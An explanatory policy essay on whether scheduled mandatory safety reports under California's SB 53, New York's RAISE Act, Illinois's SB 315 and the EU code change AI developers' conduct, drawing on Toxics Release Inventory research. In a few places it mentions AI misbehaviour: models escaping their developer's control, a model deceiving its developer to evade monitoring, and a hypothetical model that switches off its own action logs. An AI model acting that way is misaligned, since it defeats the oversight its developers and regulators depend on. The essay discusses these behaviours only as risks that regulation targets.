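# Does scheduled mandatory disclosure make AI developers safer, or only better at paperwork?

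## What must AI developers report on a schedule today?

Scheduled disclosure is a legal duty to report at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has happened. Factories in the United States have reported their toxic releases this way since the 1980s, and public companies their finances since the 1930s. Since January 2026, California has required the companies that build the most powerful AI models to send the state summaries of certain risk assessments, by default every three months. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

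A mandatory report has a real effect if it leads a company to act differently, for instance by running a test it would have skipped or holding back a model it would have released. A company might instead change only how it describes its conduct. Until recently, the effect of mandatory reports was a mostly theoretical question, because developers published safety documents voluntarily and in whatever form they liked. California's legislators gave this as a reason to act in the findings that open the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy. They acknowledged that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

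Two older American disclosure regimes offer the longest record to learn from. Industrial plants report each year to the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public database begun in 1987, how much of each listed chemical they released into air, water and land. Congress created it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Public companies file an annual report, Form 10-K, and a quarterly report, Form 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The 10-K contains audited accounts and describes the company's main risks, while the 10-Q is shorter and its accounts are unaudited.

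### Kinds of report

AI laws require some reports on a schedule and others when an incident occurs or a developer releases a new model. In California, the scheduled report is the internal-use risk summary, a quarterly filing about models that a developer uses internally. A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it and post a transparency report on its website no later than the release of a new model.

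The trigger for a report determines who controls its timing. A developer decides when to release a model, and therefore when a release-triggered report is due. The developer is also usually the first to judge whether a model's odd behaviour counts as an incident. A fixed reporting date removes this control over timing, although the developer still chooses what to write.

Anyone can read the transparency report, but developers send the internal-use risk summary confidentially to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). Customers, investors and journalists therefore cannot react to the summary.

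### Whom California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Two tests determine who must comply.

The first is computing power. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer".

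The second test is whether a frontier developer and its affiliates had combined annual gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the law's duties apply only to this group. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) noted that only a few companies may currently meet both tests, but that the number could rise quickly before 2030. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether these definitions still cover the right developers.

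The law is also limited to "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The law would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad medical advice.

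### SB 53, duty by duty

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The law lists ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the company would consider a model dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and the risks of internal use. The company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, but failing to comply with its published framework is a violation. This gives the document some force, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague.

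The company must review the framework at least once a year, but this is not quite a scheduled report, because a company that changes nothing need not publish anything. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give a website, a means of contact, the release date, the languages and output types the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part and the other steps they took under their frameworks. A "system card", the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, counts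 as the report if it contains these items.

**The internal-use risk summary** is the only true scheduled report in SB 53, and the statute covers it in one sentence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing, a large frontier developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risks from its internal use of its frontier models. The duty exists because companies use models internally before releasing them to the public, and a model that evades oversight could do harm there without being released.

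The wording gives the developer a lot of discretion. The word "any" means the developer must summarize whatever assessments exist, but the sentence does not itself require an assessment. The pressure to assess comes indirectly from the framework, which must describe how the company handles internal-use risk and which the company must follow. The statute does not specify the summary's form, length or measurements. The developer can also replace the three-month interval with another reasonable one without OES's agreement.

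OES, which receives the summaries, has even lighter duties. According to AGORA's copy of the text, it must set up a confidential channel for the summaries and restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. OES must review the incident reports that developers send, but no clause requires it to review the summaries, though it may well read them closely. Its annual public report, due from January 2027, covers only incidents. The clause that lets OES share material with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies mentions incident reports and reports from employees, but not the summaries.

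Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to OES within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report is brief. The codified section, available on the legal database CounselStack, calls for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

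The definition covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. Theft of model weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury, and a catastrophic risk counts only once it has caused harm. The fourth kind can apply before anyone is hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft to OES unless some qualifying harm followed.

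**False statements, redactions and secrecy.** No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not mislead about its compliance with its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. A developer may redact its published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them through a records request.

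Only California's attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That maximum is just under 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones must still publish transparency reports, report incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations, which gives the state one way to learn that a filing is untrue.

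### What California left out

Earlier versions of SB 53 came closer to the corporate model of public, audited reports. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a committee staff analysis for a hearing two and a half weeks before the governor signed the bill, lists what the bill's authors gave up to address opposition. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also replaced public disclosure of internal-use risk assessments with confidential summaries for OES.

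Politics partly explains SB 53's limited requirements. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened an expert group. SB 53 was written to implement that group's June 2025 report. The committee called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures", although the legislature itself called for standardised reporting. Two companies can therefore both comply with SB 53 and produce documents that nobody can compare line by line. The law creates no common unit for ranking developers, like the pounds of benzene that a regulator can use to rank chemical plants.

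### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally rather different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same computing and revenue tests as California's law, and much of the text is identical.

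Most of the differences favour the regulator. The amending bill, printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026), puts a new office in charge inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator. A developer needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for internal-use risk summaries. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, and its annual report, due from January 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to frontier model safety. It may also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could set a standard format without a new statute. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

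New York also requires a second scheduled filing, a disclosure statement that names a large frontier developer's offices, principal owners and contact people. The developer must file it every two years, or sooner if ownership or other details change. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and it must pay a share of the regulator's running costs. The statement identifies the developer to the regulator but contains no safety information.

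Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but many of its main duties start in 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies the framework, transparency report and quarterly summary from California, and the 72-hour deadline and penalty scale from New York. The summaries are due every quarter unless the state's emergency management agency agrees to another schedule. The Act sets no later start date for them, so they appear to be due from 2027, a year before the published framework.

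The new requirement is an annual outside audit. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, a large frontier developer must have an independent third party check whether it has complied with the Act's framework and reporting requirements. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Its report must describe material deviations, recommend any improvements and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

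This will be the first scheduled public report on safety practice that any of the three states requires. The auditor checks compliance, which is narrower than safety, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

### The European code

The European Union imposes similar requirements through its AI Act, which has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains how providers can meet those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this status if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and sets no revenue threshold.

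Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a framework, and then a "model report" for each covered model by the time they place it on the market. A signatory must update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed. It must also reassess its framework at least once a year. Deadlines for the first report of a serious incident range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other harms. Signatories publish summaries of these documents only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the Act up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300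 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing test | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Revenue test for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
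| Scheduled, confidential | Internal-use summary every 3 months, or on the developer's own schedule | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to another schedule | Updated model report every 6 months for the most capable models |
| Scheduled, public | None | List of developers that have filed ownership statements | Annual audit report, redacted; list of filers | None |
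| At release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report, with machine-readable summaries | Model report to the AI Office |
| After an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

As of December 2026, the scheduled safety reports that AI developers must file are confidential and largely free-form. The TRI and the 10-K are public and follow a fixed template, and these differences limit how far their track record applies to AI.

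### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law of this kind, but it may still override the state laws. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 aimed to limit "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and the White House followed it with recommendations for legislation in March 2026. In August, KPMG still thought it unclear whether the administration would challenge the three frontier laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

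The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act. In June its lead sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have pre-empted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill in the House on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. It would set national requirements for model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, scaled to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, describes the audits as annual. According to the sponsors' own summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the federal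 government could also restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. The bill would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in this area.

Senate negotiators have discussed going beyond disclosure. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed the terms under discussion from Reuters. Developers would owe a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and federal law would override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text at that point.

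A third proposal would leave the states free to do more. On 19 November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which includes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the legislative text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

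## How could filing a report change what a company does?

Several things usually have to happen in order before a report changes what a company does. The company measures something and reports the result. Someone who can act on the report reads it and does so. That action matters to the company, so it changes its conduct.

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to write code internally, tests how often the model switches off the logs that record its actions, and reports a rate of 2 percent. An engineer at the state office notices that the rate has doubled since the last filing and asks why. The company does not want a dispute with the state, so it restricts the model's access until it has fixed the problem. The filing has this effect only if the company runs the test and reports the result, rather than writing only that it "monitors model behaviour". The engineer must also know that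 2 percent is high, and the company must be unable to ignore the question safely.

A process with many steps can fail often even when each step usually succeeds. If each of the six steps here (measuring, reporting, reading, being able to act, mattering to the company, changing conduct) had an 80% chance of success, independent of the others, all six would succeed only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

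### Who might react

Most directly, a company's own managers may learn something from numbers they would not otherwise have collected, even if no outsider reads the report. Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* that the duty to produce information can prompt "reflexive" self-assessment inside a firm, even where the law sets no standard for the firm to meet. This works only if the duty leads the company to measure something new. SB 53 strictly requires only a summary of tests, and managers learn little from a summary of tests they have already seen.

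A report can lead investors to sell their shares and customers to buy from a competitor, if a comparable product exists. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, gives the example of cars. Fuel economy may sway a buyer who is choosing between two minivans, but probably not one who is choosing between a minivan and a two-seater convertible. Investors and customers also need help interpreting reports. Few shareholders study a 10-K closely, but securities analysts do, and their conclusions reach everyone else through the share price.

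People who live near a chemical plant cannot switch to a different plant, but they can complain, campaign and call a reporter. Managers may cut pollution to keep the company off a newspaper's list of the worst offenders. The victims of a catastrophe caused by a frontier model could live anywhere, so they are harder to organise than the residents of one town. This kind of pressure on AI developers would therefore have to come mainly from journalists and campaign groups.

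Being compared with rivals can push a company to change even if no customer leaves, because its managers have to explain a poor ranking to their board and to the people they want to hire. Such comparisons require reports that use the same terms and units. Companies can also copy the safeguards their rivals report. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share information about risks and safeguards with one another, and that only those who contribute should receive any.

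Regulators can respond to a report by asking questions, ordering changes, suing, or using what they learn to write a better rule years later. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs secure handling of sensitive material, the technical skill to interpret it, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. An office with excellent engineers but no legal powers can only ask a company to change. Many offices lack the engineers too. Guha and colleagues note that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022.

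Liability for false statements can change what a company does before anyone outside reads the report. A lawyer who has to approve the sentence "we test every model before internal use" will ask whether it is true. If it is not, the company can start testing every model, or it can delete the word "every". Either removes the legal risk, but deleting the word is easier. The effect of liability also depends on who can sue. Shareholders can bring valuable claims over misstatements in securities filings, and according to Guha and colleagues, sceptics attribute much of the success of securities disclosure to these suits and to analysts, more than to disclosure itself. Under SB 53, by contrast, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

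### What a confidential report closes

When a report is confidential, investors, customers, neighbours and the press cannot read it, and nobody can use it to rank rival companies publicly. Managers can still learn from it, regulators can still act on it, and false statements in it are still unlawful. But the ban on false statements is weaker than it would be for a public document, because independent researchers and competitors, who might recognise a false claim, never see the report. The state has to rely on its own staff and on employees who come forward to identify false claims.

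Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that require developers to describe their training data. It points out that a developer that publicly admits to using copyrighted or personal data increases its risk of a lawsuit, and may rationally prefer the smaller penalty for disclosing too little. A developer that reports only to a state office has less reason to hold back, although it may still worry about how the state will respond.

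Kolt and colleagues suggest a compromise. Only the government would receive commercially sensitive details of how developers build and deploy their models, but participating developers and selected outside experts would also see the information on risks and safeguards. This would restore some comparison between rivals and some expert scrutiny without making the reports public.

### Where the chain breaks

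Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in data-transparency policy, each corresponding to a different part of the chain. Their main example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post summaries of their training data.

The "specification gap" is the difference between what a law is meant to achieve and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires a developer to say whether its datasets include personal information. If the answer is yes, people still can't tell whether the model was trained on their own data. To find out, they would need a way to query the training set for a particular document, which no current policy requires. Safety reports have the same weakness if legislators want to know whether a model is dangerous but ask only about the tests its developer chose to run.

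Sometimes the information a report needs does not exist. Guha and colleagues doubt that developers can reliably predict what effects a system will have, how likely each effect is, and how serious it would be. An assessment of catastrophic risk consists largely of such predictions, so an honest report can still be wrong.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between the disclosures a law requires and the accurate disclosures it secures. Shen and colleagues think nutrition labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model, are a warning. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random in 1994, it found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture nevertheless stopped random sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Shen and colleagues think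 AB 2013 has the same problem because it names no enforcement agency, and the consumer law that would probably apply caps penalties at $2,500 per violation.

Even an accurate and relevant report may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the "impact gap". Readers may not understand the report, or may have no better product to switch to if every developer trains on much the same data. The company may also respond in ways legislators did not intend. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because manufacturers are less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods they could choose. Shen and colleagues expect AI developers to respond similarly, since they could relabel or cherry-pick datasets without using less sensitive data.

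Guha and colleagues describe a more general version of this failure, which they call the "regulatory alignment problem". A regulator turns a value into a rule and gets whatever behaviour the rule rewards, much as an AI system may pursue the objective it was given and not what its designers wanted. They call a failure in this process "regulatory mismatch". Their example is a guideline under which a hiring process looks discriminatory if it selects a protected group at less than 80 percent of the majority's rate. Companies often comply by having their software ignore any information that correlates strongly with race or sex, even if it is the best predictor of job performance. The selection rates then meet the guideline, but the hiring decisions may be less accurate and no fairer. A duty to summarise "any assessment" could go wrong in the same way if a company avoided awkward summaries by running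 fewer assessments.

The other half of the problem is "value conflict", where progress on one goal sets back another. For instance, if a law requires developers to explain how their models reach decisions, they may choose models that are easier to explain but less accurate. Requiring a long report for every release could also delay updates that fix faults.

Organisations can also avoid disclosure by interpreting definitions narrowly, even when they have no profit to protect. A 2020 executive order required US federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI systems. At most half of the agencies known to use AI published one, according to Guha and colleagues, and the border agency refused to classify its facial scanning as AI.

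### The case against mandated disclosure

Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, think mandated disclosure is a mistake. It "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good", Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of their book of the same name. They make their fullest argument in an earlier article, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), which surveys studies of loan terms, medical consent, consumer contracts and many other fields. They argue that disclosure succeeds only if legislators, the companies that disclose and the people who read the disclosures all do a long series of difficult things, which rarely happens.

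Much of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence against mandatory disclosure concerns ordinary readers. People facing a mortgage or an operation do not want to study the documents, often cannot understand them, and have dozens of other disclosures to read. This evidence applies only weakly to a safety report that specialists read as part of their job. But expertise does not remove every difficulty. Ben-Shahar and Schneider note that the boards that review medical research disagree enormously about what participants in the same study should be told.

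Their evidence about companies is more relevant to AI, and it shows that companies can produce the required documents but leave out what readers most need. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might distort medical decisions, and many presented them as rewards for better care. European law required drug leaflets to list side effects in a form patients could understand, yet 40 percent of the leaflets in one study omitted how likely any side effect was.

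Ben-Shahar and Schneider also object that disclosure lets legislators consider a problem solved and avoid the harder work of writing a substantive rule. It is easy to adopt because it costs the government almost nothing and offends few people. SB 53 partly fits this pattern because it lost its audits but kept its reports, although it is unclear whether a stricter law could have passed after the veto of SB 1047.

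The critique is strongest against disclosure meant to help individuals make careful choices. In *TMI?* (2015), a review of the book, Bubb accepts that part but rejects a general presumption against disclosure, and recommends testing which disclosures work. Orts lists several that seem to work, including fuel-economy figures, greenhouse-gas reports and audited company accounts. He also mentions tax returns, which are the closest of his examples to California's quarterly summaries because people file them on a schedule and mostly in confidence. A report can be useful even if it is confidential. Tax authorities know exactly what to ask, can check many answers against records from employers and banks, and can penalise people who lie.

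Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) give the most developed answer in *Full Disclosure*. They studied eighteen American and international disclosure policies and found that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, because the information is often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Unlike Ben-Shahar and Schneider, they blame poor design. A successful policy, they argue, produces accurate information, stays ahead of companies looking for loopholes and, above all, serves the needs of ordinary citizens. The Transparency Policy Project, which the three ran at Harvard, adds that the information must become "an intrinsic part of the decision-making routines of users and disclosers". A fuel-economy sticker can become part of both routines, because buyers see it while comparing cars and manufacturers consider their sales when designing the next model.

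Ordinary citizens don't read California's internal-use risk summaries, so what matters is how OES uses them in its routine work, and the statute doesn't tie any OES decision to them. Inside the company, the summary would be part of a routine if, for example, managers had to see the assessment before giving a model wider access to internal systems. If a compliance team puts the summary together afterwards from old test results, it probably doesn't affect anyone's decisions.

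### Real work or presentation?

A simple model, constructed for illustration, shows when a company would rather improve its safety than its report. Suppose a reader gives each report a score, and the company has a fixed budget to spend on raising it. A dollar of real safety work raises the score by *a*. A dollar of presentation, such as choosing flattering tests or polishing the wording, raises it by *b*. With probability *q*, an audit sees through the presentation and removes the gain from it. A dollar of presentation is then worth *b*(1 − *q*) on average, and a company that cares only about its score prefers real work only if

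*a* > *b*(1 − *q*).

Suppose a dollar spent on real work earns 1 point (*a* = 1) and a dollar spent on presentation earns 3 (*b* = 3). The audit must then succeed more than two-thirds of the time for real work to earn more points per dollar. If it succeeds only half the time, presentation still earns 1.5 points per dollar, so the company does no more real work than it would without an audit.

Legislators could also make presentation less rewarding. A fixed template with defined units leaves less room for clever wording. If it cut *b* to 1.5, the audit would need to succeed only a little more than one time in three. If *b* stayed at 3, a fine of 3 points for each dollar of presentation that the audit catches would lower the required success rate to the same level.

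Real safety work also benefits most companies whatever their score, for example by reducing accidents. Suppose this benefit is worth 1 per dollar spent, and each point on the score is worth *w* to the company. With no audit, a dollar of real work brings *w* + 1 and a dollar of presentation brings 3*w*. The company does real work if *w* is below one half and switches to presentation if it is above. Making the score worth more without auditing the reports can therefore make a company's conduct worse.

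The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1991 that when an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the rest. The best contract may then offer weak rewards, or none. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more drilling for the test and less of everything else. Making AI reports public could likewise do harm if readers reward a good-looking document and nobody verifies it.

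The model is simplified. It assumes that every dollar brings the same return, so the company spends its whole budget on one activity, but in practice the first hours of polishing probably help most and companies do some of both. It also fixes the budget, although higher stakes might lead a company to spend more in total and do more real work even as that work's share fell. Good presentation can also be useful, since a regulator learns more from a clear report, and auditors can mistake real work for show. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for an AI developer. California's free-form summaries do not produce a score, so the return on presentation there depends on how much it impresses the staff at OES.

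## Did the Toxics Release Inventory reduce pollution?

American factories reported releasing far smaller quantities of toxic chemicals in the mid-1990s than in the late 1980s, and the Toxics Release Inventory became the standard example of disclosure that works. Cohen (2001), in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, counted it a success but warned that unless we know how one disclosure programme succeeded, we cannot assume that another will. Economists have tried since the 1990s to find out how the inventory affected companies, and some doubt that it caused most of the fall.

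### What plants report

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 originally covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees. Such a plant must report on a listed chemical if it makes or uses more than a threshold quantity of it in a year. The threshold began at 75,000 pounds and fell to 25,000 by the third year, according to a 2018 draft of *Toxic Assets* by Moulton, Sanders and Wentland. The threshold is based on how much of the chemical a plant handles, so a plant that handles a lot must report even if little of it escapes.

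The plant files a separate form for each chemical on the list, which had about 300 entries at first and more than 600 by 1995. Since the early 1990s plants have also had to report how they manage toxic waste and what they do to prevent it, as the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in its *2003 TRI Data Uses report* (2003). The EPA publishes the figures plant by plant, about 18 months after the end of the year they cover. It released the first set, for 1987, on 19 June 1989.

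The inventory sets no limit on releases, so a plant that releases a million pounds of a chemical and reports it accurately has complied with this law. The totals also don't measure danger, since a pound of mercury counts the same as a pound of acetone. The EPA's *1998 Toxics Release Inventory* presents the data as a way to find plants and patterns that "warrant further study", and recommends combining the data with information on hazard and exposure.

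### A large fall without a baseline

Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, according to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005). *Information Regulation* (Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari, 2003) puts the fall since the inventory's first publication at 43 percent, while industrial activity rose by 28 percent. Factories therefore did not cut their releases simply by producing less.

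These figures can't show what would have happened without the inventory, because nobody tracked toxic releases nationally before 1987. If releases had already been falling by 9.5 percent a year through the 1980s, the same trend would have produced the whole 45 percent fall between 1988 and 1994, even if the inventory had no effect. The first year's data are also widely considered unreliable, so most comparisons start in 1988, after reporting had begun.

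Researchers have no comparison group either, because similar plants that did not have to report left no record of their releases. Other policies may also have reduced releases in the same period. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and the EPA ran a voluntary scheme called 33/50, in which companies agreed to cut their releases of certain chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The EPA measured those cuts from 1988 levels, which only the inventory could supply, so disclosure was arguably responsible for some of the scheme's effect.

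Economists could not test the inventory's effect on pollution directly, so they looked at whether investors, journalists or neighbours reacted to the figures, and whether the companies hurt by the reaction then polluted less.

### Investors

In an event study, economists use several months of share prices to estimate how a company's shares usually move with the market. They then predict the company's return on the day some news comes out, and call the difference between the actual and predicted return the "abnormal return". If many companies have negative abnormal returns on the same day, the news was probably bad for them.

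In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton applied this method to the day the inventory was first published and found that companies with reporting plants lost an average of $4.1 million in market value. *On the Obligation to Provide Environmental Information in the 21st Century* (Massier and Römer, 2012), which compares the main event studies, gives Hamilton's sample as 436 listed companies and the average abnormal return as about −0.3 percent. The loss was small, but it suggests that investors learned something from the inventory. Hamilton also found that newspapers were more likely to write about a company's toxic releases if its reported figures were higher.

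Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the data were released went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. The comparison group included the companies with the highest emissions relative to revenue, so the result doesn't just reflect the dirtiest companies having the most to clean up.

This correlation doesn't show that the price falls caused the emission cuts. Investors may have sold shares in companies they expected to face new rules or clean-up bills, and managers may have cut emissions because they expected the same. Cohen, who co-wrote the 1997 study, later pointed to research on spills and enforcement actions suggesting that such price falls reflect only expected penalties and clean-up costs, with no further loss from damage to reputation.

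Releasing the data every year seems to have mattered. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) followed chemical companies through six annual releases, from 1989 to 1994. Massier and Römer report that the companies' shares did not react significantly to the first release but mostly did react to the later ones. Khanna and colleagues' explanation is that investors learn little from a single year's figure, but can use a series to benchmark a company over time and notice when it gets worse. This is one of the better arguments for reports on a fixed schedule, since a company that reported only when it liked could skip its bad years.

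The chemical companies whose shares fell went on to reduce the toxic waste they released on site. But they also sent more waste to other locations, as did those whose shares rose. Some of that waste may have gone to places that handled it more safely, but a transfer can also improve a plant's own figures without reducing the amount of waste.

Pollution registers in other countries have had mixed effects on share prices. Massier and Römer found losses among German companies after a European register was published. However, reported emissions explained the losses only for companies that did not already publish environmental reports, and only when carbon dioxide was left out. In Japan, Ferraro and Uchida (2007) found no negative reaction to the first release, even for the 50 largest polluters. They thought this was because the Japanese press had paid little attention and campaign groups had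 put little pressure on companies.

### Neighbours

Supporters of the inventory expected local people to pressure polluting plants, as the words "community right-to-know" in the law's title suggest. House prices are one test of whether local people noticed the figures, because buyers who learn that a nearby plant releases more than they thought should offer less for a house.

Bui and Mayer (2003), in *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, looked for an effect on house prices in Massachusetts. They built price indexes for 231 ZIP codes from repeated sales of the same homes, so that a change in the kind of house being sold would not be mistaken for a change in prices. Neither the first release of data nor the later falls in reported pollution had a significant effect on prices. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect, and even an unusually big fall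 in releases raised prices by no more than 0.5 percent. Prices did not respond even in places where many people read newspapers.

Bui and Mayer also checked whether releases fell most in communities well placed to organise against a polluter, and found no sign that they did. However, Cohen cites a study in which states with more members of environmental organisations had larger reductions. Both findings could be true if organised groups work mainly through state politics rather than in the neighbourhood around each plant.

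A ZIP code may be too large an area to show an effect. Oberholzer-Gee and Mitsunari used records of 40,863 individual home sales around Philadelphia, from the year before and the year after the first data release, and measured pollution in quarter-mile rings around each home. Prices near polluting plants fell after the release, but the effect disappeared for plants more than a mile away and, surprisingly, for those very close by. The closest neighbours may already have known about the pollution.

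A later rule change provided a better test. For the 1998 reporting year, the EPA added seven industries to the inventory, including coal- and oil-fired power plants and mines. When it published the figures in May 2000, the national total nearly tripled to 7.3 billion pounds. The newly listed plants had already been polluting, so the public's information changed suddenly without a sudden change in pollution. The published version of *Toxic Assets* (Moulton, Sanders and Wentland 2024) used national data from the property company Zillow to compare home sales before and after the news coverage. Prices fell, but only within half a mile of plants that reported more than 100 tons.

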